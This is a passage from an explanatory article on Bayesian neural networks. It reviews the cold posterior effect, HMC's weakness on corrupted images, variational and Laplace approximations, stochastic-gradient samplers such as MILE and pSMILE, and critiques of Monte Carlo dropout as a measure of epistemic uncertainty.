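Other results make the prior look less important. When Izmailov and colleagues changed its variance, HMC beat ordinary training at every value they tried. On the film reviews, three shapes of prior gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. They argue that the architecture has more influence, since it determines which functions the random weights produce. Noci and colleagues also cite mixed results from other priors. Priors that allow occasional large weights reduced the cold posterior effect in fully connected networks and improved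 their predictions. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, correlated priors improved the predictions but did not seem to reduce the effect.

Several of these explanations can be put in terms of underfitting, which means that the posterior at T = 1 matches the training data less closely than it should. Ignoring the extra information from augmentation has this result, and so does overstating the label noise. Pitas and Arbel give a more general reason why T = 1 need not be best. Let q be any distribution over the weights. With high probability over the choice of n training examples,

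average test loss ≤ average training loss + (T/n) · [distance of q from the prior + a term that does not depend on q]

where both losses are averages over networks drawn from q, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The ordinary posterior is the q that makes the right-hand side smallest at T = 1. But the inequality holds for other values of T too, and with limited data a lower one may give a better bound. On three regression problems and one set of handwritten digits, the bound closely followed the test loss as the temperature changed. Calculating it requires quantities that nobody knows in practice, so it helps to explain the effect but does not tell a practitioner which temperature to use.

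No single explanation covers all the evidence, and Noci and colleagues expect no simple fix. The film review result is still puzzling because that experiment used no augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues reported 81% accuracy at T = 1, while Izmailov and colleagues got 85.5% from the same code with its default settings. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a reason to question both priors and inference methods, and cites evidence that the effect depends on the architecture. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that programs learning to play simple video games also scored higher at lower temperatures.

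### Worse than one network on corrupted images

The right-hand column of the HMC results is harder to reconcile with the Bayesian ideal than the cold posterior effect. It shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images altered in 16 ways, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of intensity. Overall, HMC did about as well as one ordinary network and six points worse than the ensemble. At high intensities the single network did better than HMC. For example, it correctly classified 69% of the most heavily pixelated images, compared with 44% for HMC.

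HMC's accuracy and likelihood were poor on most corruptions, though its calibration results were mixed. This was surprising because a faithful account of uncertainty should be most useful on unfamiliar inputs. A batch-based sampler that matched HMC's predictions less closely scored 78.8%, the highest of all the methods. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that when approximate Bayesian methods do well on corrupted images, it may be because they approximate the posterior badly.

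*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson et al., 2021) traces the problem to weights that the training data do not constrain. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, many pixels near the edge are black, with a value of zero, in every image. In a fully connected network, the weights that multiply these pixels never affect a prediction on the training data. The likelihood therefore does not depend on these weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each posterior sample gives them random values, which have no effect while the pixels stay black. When noise brightens a pixel, each sample multiplies it by a different random number and passes the result to the next layer.

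Ordinary training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which corresponds to the Gaussian prior. Because the data don't constrain these weights, the penalty pulls them towards zero, and the pixel ends up with almost no effect on the predictions of a single network or an ensemble of such networks.

Averaging the samples cancels the random contributions to the mean prediction in a linear model, but not necessarily in a network with ReLU units. Suppose that a ReLU unit receives only this pixel, and that its weight is +1 in half the samples and −1 in the other half. When the pixel changes from 0 to 1, the unit's output rises to 1 in the first half and stays at 0 in the second. The average output rises from 0 to 0.5, although the average weight is zero.

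The argument extends beyond black pixels. If two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference between the weights, which keeps its prior spread. When noise makes the pixels unequal, that difference affects the network's output. Convolutional networks have the same weakness with regularities inside the small patches that their filters cover. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this explanation on MNIST by adding noise only in the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This damaged the HMC average but hardly affected the single network. Noise in the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

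One could argue that a bright edge pixel should affect the model average's predictions. The training data contain no evidence about what such a pixel means, and under an independent Gaussian prior it could matter as much as a bright pixel in the centre. A person would assume that it matters very little. On this view, the fault lies in the prior, and exact inference carries its effects into the predictions.

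Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues therefore tried a first-layer prior with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs and ε is small. This prior keeps weights close to zero in directions where the inputs do not vary. It made HMC much more robust, and competitive with deep ensembles, on a fully connected network for MNIST and a convolutional one for CIFAR-10, but HMC still did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. Cooling was less reliable. At T = 0.01 it helped against some kinds of noise, worsened performance on other MNIST corruptions, and gave only a marginal overall improvement on CIFAR-10. The networks in these experiments were small.

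### Do large datasets make the question moot?

In classical statistics, more data eventually make the choice of prior unimportant. In the regression example, the variance of the weight after N observations is 1/(N + 1), so ten times as much data leaves about a tenth of the epistemic uncertainty. If neural networks behaved like this, a Bayesian average would add little once the dataset was large enough.

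In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured how epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement among a model's sampled predictions, changes with the number of training examples, N. They measured it as mutual information and tested ResNets and vision transformers with several approximate Bayesian methods and deep ensembles. In most experiments it followed a power law, N^γ. They recovered the classical exponent, γ = −1, when they replaced a small network with a linear approximation. For full networks, the exponent varied with the architecture, method and training schedule in ways they could not predict. They conclude that available datasets are usually too small to make epistemic uncertainty negligible.

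Some of their results do not fit a declining curve. With one training method that favours solutions in flat regions of the loss, the measured epistemic uncertainty rose as data were added. When they fine-tuned Phi-2, a language model, the uncertainty stayed level however much new data they used, probably because the model had already seen so much text. In vision transformers, the exponent for the number of weights was between 0 and −0.2, so a network ten times as large would have at least 63% as much epistemic uncertainty as the smaller one.

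These figures measure disagreement among sampled networks, which is not the same as ignorance. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that networks of one architecture can all make the same mistake, and their disagreement gives no sign of it. They split the avoidable part of a model's loss in two:

average loss of the members − lowest possible loss = (average loss of the members − loss of the ensemble) + (loss of the ensemble − lowest possible loss)

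The first bracket is the gain from combining the members, and it is zero if they all agree. The second is the error that remains after combining them. Part of this error comes from whatever no network of that size can represent, and that part would remain even with a perfect posterior over the weights of that architecture.

Across several families of language models, the disagreement shrank in proportion to the number of weights raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20, and the remaining error to a power between −0.17 and −0.33. Making a model ten times as large would therefore reduce the disagreement by 17% to 37% and the remaining error by 32% to 53%. The estimate for the remaining error depends on the lowest possible loss, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues can only bound. In their own small models, adding training data beyond a moderate amount barely changed the disagreement.

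## How far do approximate Bayesian methods get?

Approximate Bayesian methods replace the exact posterior with something feasible to compute. Variational inference, the Laplace approximation and SWAG approximate the posterior with a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. Stochastic-gradient samplers still sample the weights, as HMC does, but they use small batches of data and usually skip the test that accepts or rejects each step. Sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as ordinary training. Work published in 2025 and 2026 brought sampling time much closer to training time for networks with millions of weights.

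### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into one of optimisation. It picks a family of simple distributions q(w) and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = average over q of log [q(w) / p(w | D)]

Nobody can calculate this directly, because the posterior contains the unknown p(D). But Bayes' rule allows a rearrangement:

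log p(D) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ posterior)

ELBO = average over q of log p(D | w) − KL(q ‖ prior)

The KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO is never larger than log p(D), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, raising the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The ELBO has two terms, neither of which contains p(D). The first rewards fitting the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior.

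The usual choice for q is the mean-field Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent and gives each its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Blundell et al. (2015) showed how to fit it with standard deep learning tools in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. Each training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a standard Gaussian number ξ for each weight, and set w = μ + σξ.
2. Run a batch of data through the network with these weights, and calculate the gradient of the negative ELBO with respect to μ and σ.
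3. Move μ and σ a small step downhill.

The method stores two numbers per weight, μ and σ, so a network with 11.2 million weights has 22.4 million adjustable numbers. The gradients for μ and σ are simple functions of the gradient that ordinary training calculates, so a training step with one draw takes little more computation than usual. As with HMC, prediction needs one pass for each sampled network. On MNIST, Blundell and colleagues got results comparable to those of dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training. Some researchers interpret Monte Carlo dropout, the subject of the next section, as variational inference too.

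### Why the variance comes out too small

The mean-field assumption has a predictable effect when weights are correlated. Suppose a posterior over two weights is Gaussian with mean 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Let q have independent weights with variances s₁ and s₂. Up to a constant, the divergence is

KL = ½ · [(s₁ + s₂) / (1 − 0.9²) − log s₁ − log s₂]

and its minimum is at s₁ = s₂ = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Each weight gets a standard deviation of 0.44, when the correct value is 1.

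This happens because the divergence averages over q, so it is large when q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but barely increases when q leaves out regions the posterior covers. The posterior here is a narrow ridge along the diagonal. A round q as wide as the ridge is long would spill over both sides, so the best q is small enough to nearly fit inside. Averaging over the posterior instead would give the correct variances, but that requires samples from it.

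The approximation q can make the variance of a prediction too small or too large. In a linear model, the input (1, 1) gives the prediction w₁ + w₂, whose variance is 3.8 under the posterior but 0.38 under q, a tenfold underestimate. The input (1, −1) gives w₁ − w₂, whose variance is 0.2 under the posterior but 0.38 under q, nearly twice as large. A method known for overconfidence can therefore also overestimate the variance of some predictions, as it did in the Gaussian examples in the previous section.

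A posterior with several modes causes a larger error. Suppose the posterior for a single weight has two equally probable Gaussian peaks, at −10 and +10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A q that matches only one peak has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. A q with the correct overall mean and variance has a divergence of about 18, because much of its probability falls between the peaks, where the posterior is close to zero. Optimisation therefore settles on one peak, giving a standard deviation of 1 when the true one is about 10. Gillis and Trappenberg say this concentration on a single mode is the likely reason variational networks have done worse than deep ensembles in benchmarks.

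### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that has already finished training. Let ŵ be its weights, and suppose that training found a minimum of U(w), the height of the surface on which HMC's puck slides. Near a minimum, a smooth surface is shaped like a bowl:

U(w) ≈ U(ŵ) + ½ · (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

The Hessian matrix H contains the second derivatives of U at ŵ. A quadratic U corresponds to a Gaussian posterior, here with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. The variance is small in directions where the loss rises steeply and large in flat directions. For linear regression, U is exactly quadratic. In the earlier example with one weight and nine observations, H is 10, which gives the same variance as before, 0.1.

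For a neural network, the approximation is good only close to ŵ. If the posterior falls steeply on one side of ŵ and gently on the other, a symmetric Gaussian is too wide on the steep side and too narrow on the gentle side. The Gaussian also misses every other mode, because the curvature at ŵ contains no information about them.

The main practical problem is the size of H, which has d² entries for d weights. Kronecker-factored curvature makes it manageable with two simplifications. It ignores interactions between layers, and within each layer it treats the inputs as independent of the loss gradients at the outputs. The gradient for the weight from input j to output i is aⱼgᵢ, where aⱼ is the value of the input and gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The entry of H for this weight and the weight from input l to output k is roughly the average of aⱼaₗ · gᵢgₖ over the training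 data. The method replaces it with the average of aⱼaₗ times the average of gᵢgₖ, so it stores only one small matrix for the inputs and one for the outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this cuts the number of entries from 69 billion to 524,288.

### Uncertainty in the last layer only

Applying the Laplace approximation to only the last layer takes less computation and memory. The earlier layers stay fixed and act as a function φ(x) that turns an input x into a list of features, and the last layer is a linear model of these features. For regression, this is the exact calculation from the section on linear models, with φ(x) in place of x and an epistemic variance of φ(x)ᵀSφ(x). In a ResNet-18 that sorts images into ten classes, the last layer has 5,130 weights. Their full covariance matrix takes about 105 megabytes, compared with 500 terabytes for the whole network. As Gillis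 and Trappenberg note, anyone can add this approximation to a trained network without retraining it.

Even this small amount of Bayesian inference reduces the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the data. For a classifier with two classes, let the difference between the class scores have mean m and variance v. The averaged probability of the leading class is then close to

1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

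Far enough from the data, the features grow in proportion to the distance, and so do the logit's mean m and standard deviation √v. When both reach 10, a network with fixed weights gives a confidence of 99.995%, while the averaged probability is 83%. The average stays near 83% as the input moves farther away, instead of tending to 1, but that is still high for an input unlike anything in the training data.

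Last-layer methods also treat the features as correct, so they can miss unfamiliar inputs. If a network maps a photograph of an unfamiliar animal to the same features as a typical cat, the last layer gives both the same uncertainty. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is designed to prevent this. During training, it limits how much each layer can stretch its input, which helps keep inputs that are far apart from getting similar features. It also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. In practice this is a linear model on a set of random functions of the features, with a Gaussian posterior over its weights, so it is close to last-layer Laplace. Unlike Laplace, SNGP has to be part of the network from the start of training.

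Variational Bayesian last layers instead learn the Gaussian over the last layer's weights during training, using a lower bound that needs no random draws, and return a predictive distribution in one pass. Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP among the strongest single-network methods and report that it matches deep ensembles on calibration and on detecting unfamiliar inputs. However, none of these last-layer methods represents disagreement between modes, because they all rely on one set of features.

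Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) fits a Gaussian over all of a network's weights using a single training run. Late in training, the weights keep moving around a low region of the loss because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. SWAG records their mean and covariance, then samples networks from the Gaussian with those values. However, the spread of the weights depends on the learning rate and batch size as well as on the posterior, so the Gaussian may be too wide or too narrow. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, SWAG is well calibrated on familiar data but weaker at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and fitting it to several separately trained networks closes much of the gap to deep ensembles.

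### Sampling with small batches

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed in 2011, samples from the posterior with a small change to ordinary training. Each step moves the weights downhill and then adds random noise:

w ← w − (ε/2) · ĝ(w) + √ε · ξ

Here ε is the step size, ξ is a standard Gaussian vector, and ĝ(w) estimates the gradient ∇U(w) from a batch, scaled up to the full dataset. The noise keeps the weights from settling at the minimum. With exact gradients and very small steps, the weights spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

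With steps of a practical size, there are two sources of error. Take a single weight whose posterior is a standard Gaussian, so that the correct variance is 1 and the exact slope is w. If the batch adds an error with variance s² to the slope, the samples end up with variance

(1 + εs²/4) / (1 − ε/4)

The denominator comes from taking finite steps without an accept-or-reject test, and the s² term comes from the batches. The table uses s² = 100. Its last column is the number of steps after which about a third of the starting point's influence remains.

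| Step size ε | Variance with exact slope | Variance with batches | Steps to forget the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 3.59 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 1.003 | 1.25 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.03 | 2,000 |

In this example, using batches causes far more error than omitting the test. Smaller steps reduce both errors but slow the sampler proportionally, so a practitioner has to trade bias against running time.

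*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* gives a more general argument for dropping the test. A sampler's error has three sources: it may not have reached the posterior yet, its steps have a finite size, and it collects only finitely many samples. The test removes the step-size error, but it forces the sampler to take shorter steps as the number of weights grows, which makes the other two errors worse. Without the test, a slightly smaller step makes the step-size error negligible compared with the other two.

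An experiment in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2024) supports this. On a simple linear classifier of clothing images, a sampler with the test needed steps about 100 times smaller than one without it, and the two were about equally well calibrated. The paper also shows how to reduce the error from batches. Its sampler adds momentum and friction to the Langevin update, and goes through the batches in order and then in reverse, so that much of the error cancels. Halving the step size then divides the bias by about four, whereas with randomly drawn batches it would only halve it.

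The proof assumes that the surface U has a single valley, which is not true of a neural network. Paulin and colleagues therefore modify U. They train a network, average its weights over the last few epochs to get w*, and add a penalty of 25 · |w − w*|² to U, which keeps the samples close to w*. This makes sampling much easier, but the samples no longer come from the posterior. The prior in their experiments has a standard deviation of 1, so a weight that the data do not constrain should also have a standard deviation of 1 in the posterior. With the penalty, its standard deviation is about 0.14.

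Their largest network had 73 million weights and classified CIFAR-10 images. They trained it for 30 epochs, then sampled for 60. Accuracy was 89.8%, compared with 89.4% for the averaged weights w* alone, and the negative log-likelihood fell from 0.56 to 0.31. They note that the accuracy slightly exceeds the 89.6% that HMC reached after 60 million epochs, though HMC used a network with about 270 times fewer weights. They made four runs and did not compare this network with an ensemble. On three smaller tasks, with networks of 0.9 to 1.6 million weights, sampling gave small gains in accuracy and larger gains in calibration over ensembles of the same size.

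### Starting the chains from trained networks

Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles, or MILE, also starts from trained networks but adds no penalty. It trains several networks separately, as for a deep ensemble, and starts one chain from each. This avoids the long search for a region of high probability, during which earlier samplers often got stuck. Each chain moves through the space of weights at constant speed, and the gradient changes only its direction. If the steps were infinitely small, this motion would conserve a quantity analogous to energy. Changes in that quantity therefore measure the numerical error, and the algorithm uses them to adjust the step size.

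Every chain takes 60,000 steps, of which 50,000 are for settling down and tuning. It keeps 100 or 1,000 networks from the remaining 10,000 steps. Each step calculates the gradient over the full dataset twice, so a chain needs 120,000 of these calculations. The No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning version of HMC, needed about 1.1 million gradient calculations on the same tasks.

On six tabular datasets, including bicycle rentals and protein measurements, MILE made smaller errors than the deep ensemble it started from and assigned higher probability to the true outcomes. On the bicycle data, training the ensemble took 5.7 minutes and MILE's sampling took another 5.4, whereas sampling with the No-U-Turn Sampler would have taken 48. These networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units. The largest network in the study, which classified film reviews, had 106,190 weights and reached 78.8% accuracy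 with MILE and 78.6% with the ensemble.

Sommer and colleagues adapted the method to batches. Their sampler, pSMILE, adds no artificial noise because using batches already introduces some. This noise biases the samples when it is stronger in some directions than in others, so pSMILE keeps a running estimate of the noise in each weight's gradient and rescales the weights to make the noise roughly equal. The correction treats each weight separately, so it can't remove all of the bias. On an artificial ten-dimensional Gaussian with uneven noise, the correction cut a measure of bias from 0.245 to 0.038, compared with 0.0001 for the full-data version.

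pSMILE also cancels any step whose energy error is above roughly the 98th percentile of recent errors. This replaces the accept-or-reject test at almost no cost, but without the test's guarantee. On ResNet-18, a version of the sampler without this rule broke down completely and classified images no better than chance.

The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million weights. NLL is negative log-likelihood. "Eight runs" means eight separately trained networks, or chains started from eight such networks. Cyclical SGLD alternates between large steps that explore and small steps that sample. SGHMC is a batch-based sampler with momentum, and IVON is a recent variational inference method.

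| Method | Accuracy, one run | NLL, one run | Accuracy, eight runs | NLL, eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.4% | 0.439 | 90.0% | 0.303 |
| Laplace | 89.2% | 0.453 | – | – |
| IVON | 87.4% | 1.616 | – | – |
| SGHMC | 87.2% | 0.387 | 91.0% | 0.291 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 88.4% | 0.365 | 91.4% | 0.258 |
| pSMILE | 88.6% | 0.355 | 91.4% | 0.260 |

All three samplers beat the deep ensemble, and pSMILE was no better than cyclical SGLD, which dates from 2020. The two optimisation-based methods did badly on likelihood. IVON's result may be partly due to its settings, which Sommer and colleagues mostly left at their defaults. The Laplace approximation's high accuracy probably comes from its separate training run, because the approximation keeps the trained weights as its centre.

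The gains over ordinary training also depend on a weak baseline. The ordinary ResNet-20 in the cold posterior experiments, trained with data augmentation, scored 92.2%, higher than any result in the table.

On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, pSMILE and a deep ensemble each used four runs of a Vision Transformer with 22 million weights. pSMILE's predicted probabilities were much better, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.77 compared with 0.99 for the ensemble, but its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 77.3% compared with 76.9%. The 0.77 was the best result from four step sizes. The others gave 0.89, 0.94 and 1.06, and the 1.06, from the largest step, was worse than the ensemble's result.

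pSMILE was more forgiving on a small language model with 10.8 million weights. There the measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of characters among which the model is undecided at each point, so lower is better. With a badly chosen step size, SGHMC's perplexity rose to 10.9, while pSMILE stayed at 4.4, about the same as the deep ensemble. At their best step sizes, SGHMC reached 4.26 and pSMILE 4.30.

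### Does sampling now cost about as much as training?

Emanuel Sommer and David Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* that researchers should stop refining simple approximations to the posterior and work on sampling instead. Their central claim is that once optimisation has given each chain a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as that optimisation did. Both also co-authored MILE and pSMILE, which provide much of the evidence.

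The timings broadly support these claims. In the six MILE experiments, sampling took between 0.95 and 4 times as long as training the ensemble, with the highest ratio on the smallest dataset. For pSMILE, the ratio was about 1.1 on ResNet-18 and 2.6 on the small language model. Paulin and colleagues used twice as many epochs for sampling as for training. By comparison, HMC needed as much computation as 120,000 training runs.

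But the starting points are trained networks, so sampling requires computation beyond that needed for a deep ensemble. Eight chains on ResNet-18 take about as much computation as training 17 networks, so an ensemble of 17 would be a fairer comparison than the ensemble of eight in the table. Sommer and Rügamer reply that sampling does better even when the ensemble gets as much computation or more. In their example, which predicts the noise from aircraft wings using a network with three hidden layers of 16 units, it took an ensemble of 35 networks to match a single chain, and the ensemble took longer to run. But on the much larger ResNet-18, one pSMILE chain had a negative log-likelihood of 0.355, clearly worse than the 0.303 of the ensemble of eight.

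Chains that start from trained networks mostly explore the region around their starting points, and each contributes the same number of samples. A mode's weight among the samples therefore depends on how often training ends there, not on its posterior probability. Sommer and Rügamer suggest weighting the samples as a possible improvement.

Scale is another limit. The largest fully sampled model in Sommer and Rügamer's table is the 73-million-weight network, and its samples come from the restricted target around one solution. The only larger model in the table is a language model, and only a small part of it was sampled. Sommer and Rügamer say their argument mainly concerns mid-sized networks, for which sampling is already practical. For the largest models, they expect any organisation able to train one could also store several copies, and they see sampling only part of the weights as the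 realistic option for everyone else.

Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can show these chains have converged. Since no realistic amount of computation guarantees convergence in a large network, they describe sampling as another approximate method and defend it on its results. They also consider the usual convergence tests unreliable for neural networks. This defence is reasonable, but it no longer rests on the traditional reason for preferring sampling, which was that it would eventually produce the right answer. Better test scores can't replace that guarantee, because, as Sommer and colleagues themselves warn, a good likelihood does not imply a faithful approximation of the posterior. On corrupted images, the sampler that followed HMC less closely did better.

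Prediction still takes far more computation with sampling, as it did with HMC. The eight ResNet-18 chains store 800 networks. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction with recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when the work is spread over ten processor cores. They regard this as the main practical obstacle once sampling is efficient. They recommend storing most of the samples, since disk space is cheap, and then compressing them into a smaller set that gives similar predictions. How to compress them well is still an open problem.

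## What does Monte Carlo dropout measure?

Unlike the samplers in the previous section, which store hundreds of networks, Monte Carlo dropout stores only one and gets varied predictions from it by switching off random parts. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, presented this as approximate Bayesian inference that needs no change to the network or its training. The method is easy to use and still popular, but there are good reasons to doubt that the spread of its predictions measures epistemic uncertainty.

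### The procedure

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. For each training example, it switches off each hidden unit with probability r, the dropout rate, by setting the unit's output to zero. The pattern of units on and off is called the mask. Training on that example adjusts only the weights of the units left on, and the next example gets a new mask, so the network cannot depend too heavily on any single unit. At prediction time, people normally switch all the units on and multiply their outgoing weights by 1 − r, which keeps the outputs at about the same average size as in training.

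Monte Carlo dropout instead keeps the random masks at prediction time.

1. Draw a mask and run the input through the network.
2. Repeat this with fresh masks until there are T predictions.
3. Use their mean as the prediction and their variance as the epistemic part of the uncertainty.
4. For regression, add the variance σ² of the noise in the outcome.

The last step accounts for the aleatoric uncertainty, because changing the dropout masks varies only the network's estimate of the average outcome. For classification, one averages the softmax probabilities, which already account for randomness in the label.

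For example, take a network with two hidden units that contribute 2 and 4 to the output for some input. With r = 0.5, the four possible masks are equally likely.

| Units left on | Output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| first only | 2 |
| second only | 4 |
| both | 6 |

The mean is 3 and the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. If σ² is 1, the total variance is 6. Ordinary dropout, with all units on and the weights halved, also predicts 3, but gives no variance.

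If another input makes the two units contribute 10 and −4, the four outputs are 0, 10, −4 and 6. Their mean is still 3, but their variance is 29. The spread therefore measures how much the prediction changes when units are dropped, and it is large when the prediction depends on big contributions that partly cancel. This example does not establish whether the spread is related to a lack of data.

### The Bayesian argument

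Gal and Ghahramani's answer is that dropout training is a form of variational inference. The argument goes as follows.

1. Put a Gaussian prior with variance α² on each weight.
2. Choose an unusual family for the approximation q. Each member has a fixed table of weights M. To draw a network from q, toss a coin for each unit and set all its outgoing weights to zero with probability r. A draw from q is therefore the network M with a random dropout mask.
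3. Write down the ELBO, and estimate its first term, the average log-likelihood under q, by drawing one mask for each training example. With Gaussian noise, this term becomes the squared error of a network trained with dropout.
4. Approximate the second term, the divergence of q from the prior. The part that depends on M is (1 − r)|M|²/(2α²), where |M|² is the sum of the squared weights. This has the same form as weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights.

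Maximising the ELBO is then the same as minimising

average of ½(y − ŷ)² over the N training examples + λ|M|²

with λ = (1 − r)σ²/(2Nα²). This is ordinary dropout training with weight decay λ. Averaging predictions over random masks approximates the Bayesian model average, with q in place of the posterior.

The formula for λ also links the noise variance to the training settings. With 1,000 examples, λ = 0.0001, r = 0.5 and α² = 1, it gives σ² = 0.4. In their regression tests, Gal and Ghahramani instead chose the σ² that gave the best likelihood on held-out data and calculated the weight decay λ from it.

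In the fourth step, the divergence between q and the prior is infinite, because q puts all its probability on separate points while the prior spreads its probability smoothly. Gal and Ghahramani make the divergence finite by replacing each point with an extremely narrow Gaussian. It then contains a term that grows without limit as the Gaussians narrow, but if their width is fixed, this term is constant and doesn't affect which M is best. Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Dropout*, treat the infinite divergence as a flaw in the objective and propose a different measure of closeness. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, avoids the infinite divergence with a prior that allows only the finitely many numbers a computer can represent, and shows that the terms involving M and r stay the same.

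Gal and Ghahramani also connect dropout to deep Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, defined by a covariance that specifies how similar the function's values at two inputs should be. They use a covariance that measures how strongly two inputs activate the same random hidden units, averaged over infinitely many units. Replacing this average with one over K sampled units gives a network with K hidden units. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one process into the next, and the same replacement turns it into a network with several layers.

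This connection is the source of the claim that dropout is "mathematically equivalent" to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process. The derivation shows that training searches for the best approximation within the family of masked networks, but it doesn't show that the best one is accurate.

### The original experiments

On ten regression datasets, Gal and Ghahramani's dropout networks had better likelihoods than two earlier approximate Bayesian methods. But this is weak evidence about the spread across masks, because the likelihood also depends on the mean predictions and on σ². On the Boston house-price dataset, the negative log-likelihood was 2.46 with dropout and 2.57 with the better of the other two methods. With the dropout rate set to zero, so that all the variance came from σ², it was still 2.59.

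Another experiment tested how well the networks extrapolated from about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. None predicted the later values well. With a ReLU network, the spread of predictions across dropout masks grew with distance from the data, which would at least warn a user. With a tanh network, the spread stayed bounded.

The two-unit example suggests why. Far from the data, the output of an active ReLU unit grows in proportion to the distance. If both contributions double, from 2 and 4 to 4 and 8, the standard deviation across masks doubles too. This growth would occur however much data the network was trained on. A tanh unit's output never exceeds 1, so its contribution levels off.

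### Does the spread shrink as data accumulate?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as relevant data arrive. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that dropout's spread need not. Their simplest case is a network that estimates the average of some quantity. It has d units with equal weights, and its output is the sum of the weights of the units left on. After training, the spread across masks satisfies

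standard deviation / mean = √(r / (d(1 − r)))

This formula does not include the number of observations, so with 100 units and r = 0.5, the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean however many observations there are.

The next table compares this with the exact posterior for the earlier single-weight regression example, where the noise and prior variances were both 1. The observations average 2, and the dropout network has no weight decay.

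| Observations | Standard deviation, exact posterior | Standard deviation, dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 9,999 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Dropout understates the uncertainty in the first row and greatly overstates it in the last. Its standard deviation also depends on the size of the prediction. It would be 2.0 if the observations averaged 20, and 0 if they averaged 0, even after a single observation.

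In the Bayesian argument, the weight decay λ gets smaller as the dataset grows, but this doesn't shrink the standard deviation relative to the mean, because changing λ scales both by the same factor. Osband and colleagues also prove that, for any network with a fixed penalty on the weights, duplicating the whole training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They call this result "somewhat contrived", since real data rarely arrive as exact copies.

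A spread that never shrinks can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Each time, it draws one random prediction of the payout from each machine and plays the one with the higher prediction. With a reasonable posterior, the predictions vary less over time and the program almost stops playing the worse machine. With dropout at a fixed rate, a mask can always switch off every unit behind one of the predictions, so the program never stops making mistakes. Osband and colleagues prove that its expected losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while with better posterior approximations they grow roughly with the logarithm of that number.

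Gal and Ghahramani's own experiment with a simple game fits this account. Their program, which used dropout to choose its moves, reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training. A program that explored by making occasional random moves took 175 batches. The dropout program stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which they attribute to the random moves it was still making.

### Modes that come from the masks

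In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue that the modes of q come from the dropout masks and give no information about the posterior. Gal and Ghahramani describe q as highly multimodal, which might otherwise seem an advantage over a Gaussian with a single peak.

If two weights can each be dropped and training ends with M = (2, 4), the approximation puts all its probability on four points: (2, 4), (2, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0). It does this even if the true posterior is one narrow peak. If the true posterior has two peaks, the four points can't move independently to match them, because M determines all four. With P such weights, the approximation has up to 2^P points but only P adjustable numbers.

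Le Folgoc and colleagues illustrate this with a curve that sums ten bump-shaped functions with random heights. They fitted a model of the same form to noisy points on the curve. The exact posterior over the ten heights is Gaussian. Dropout gives only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible curves, none of which is the true one, so it assigns the true model zero probability. The Gaussian approximations all gave the true model a positive density.

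Giving the true weights zero probability is not very damaging by itself, because a set of 720 HMC samples almost certainly leaves them out too. But HMC samples fill in the posterior as their number grows, whereas further dropout samples only revisit the same points.

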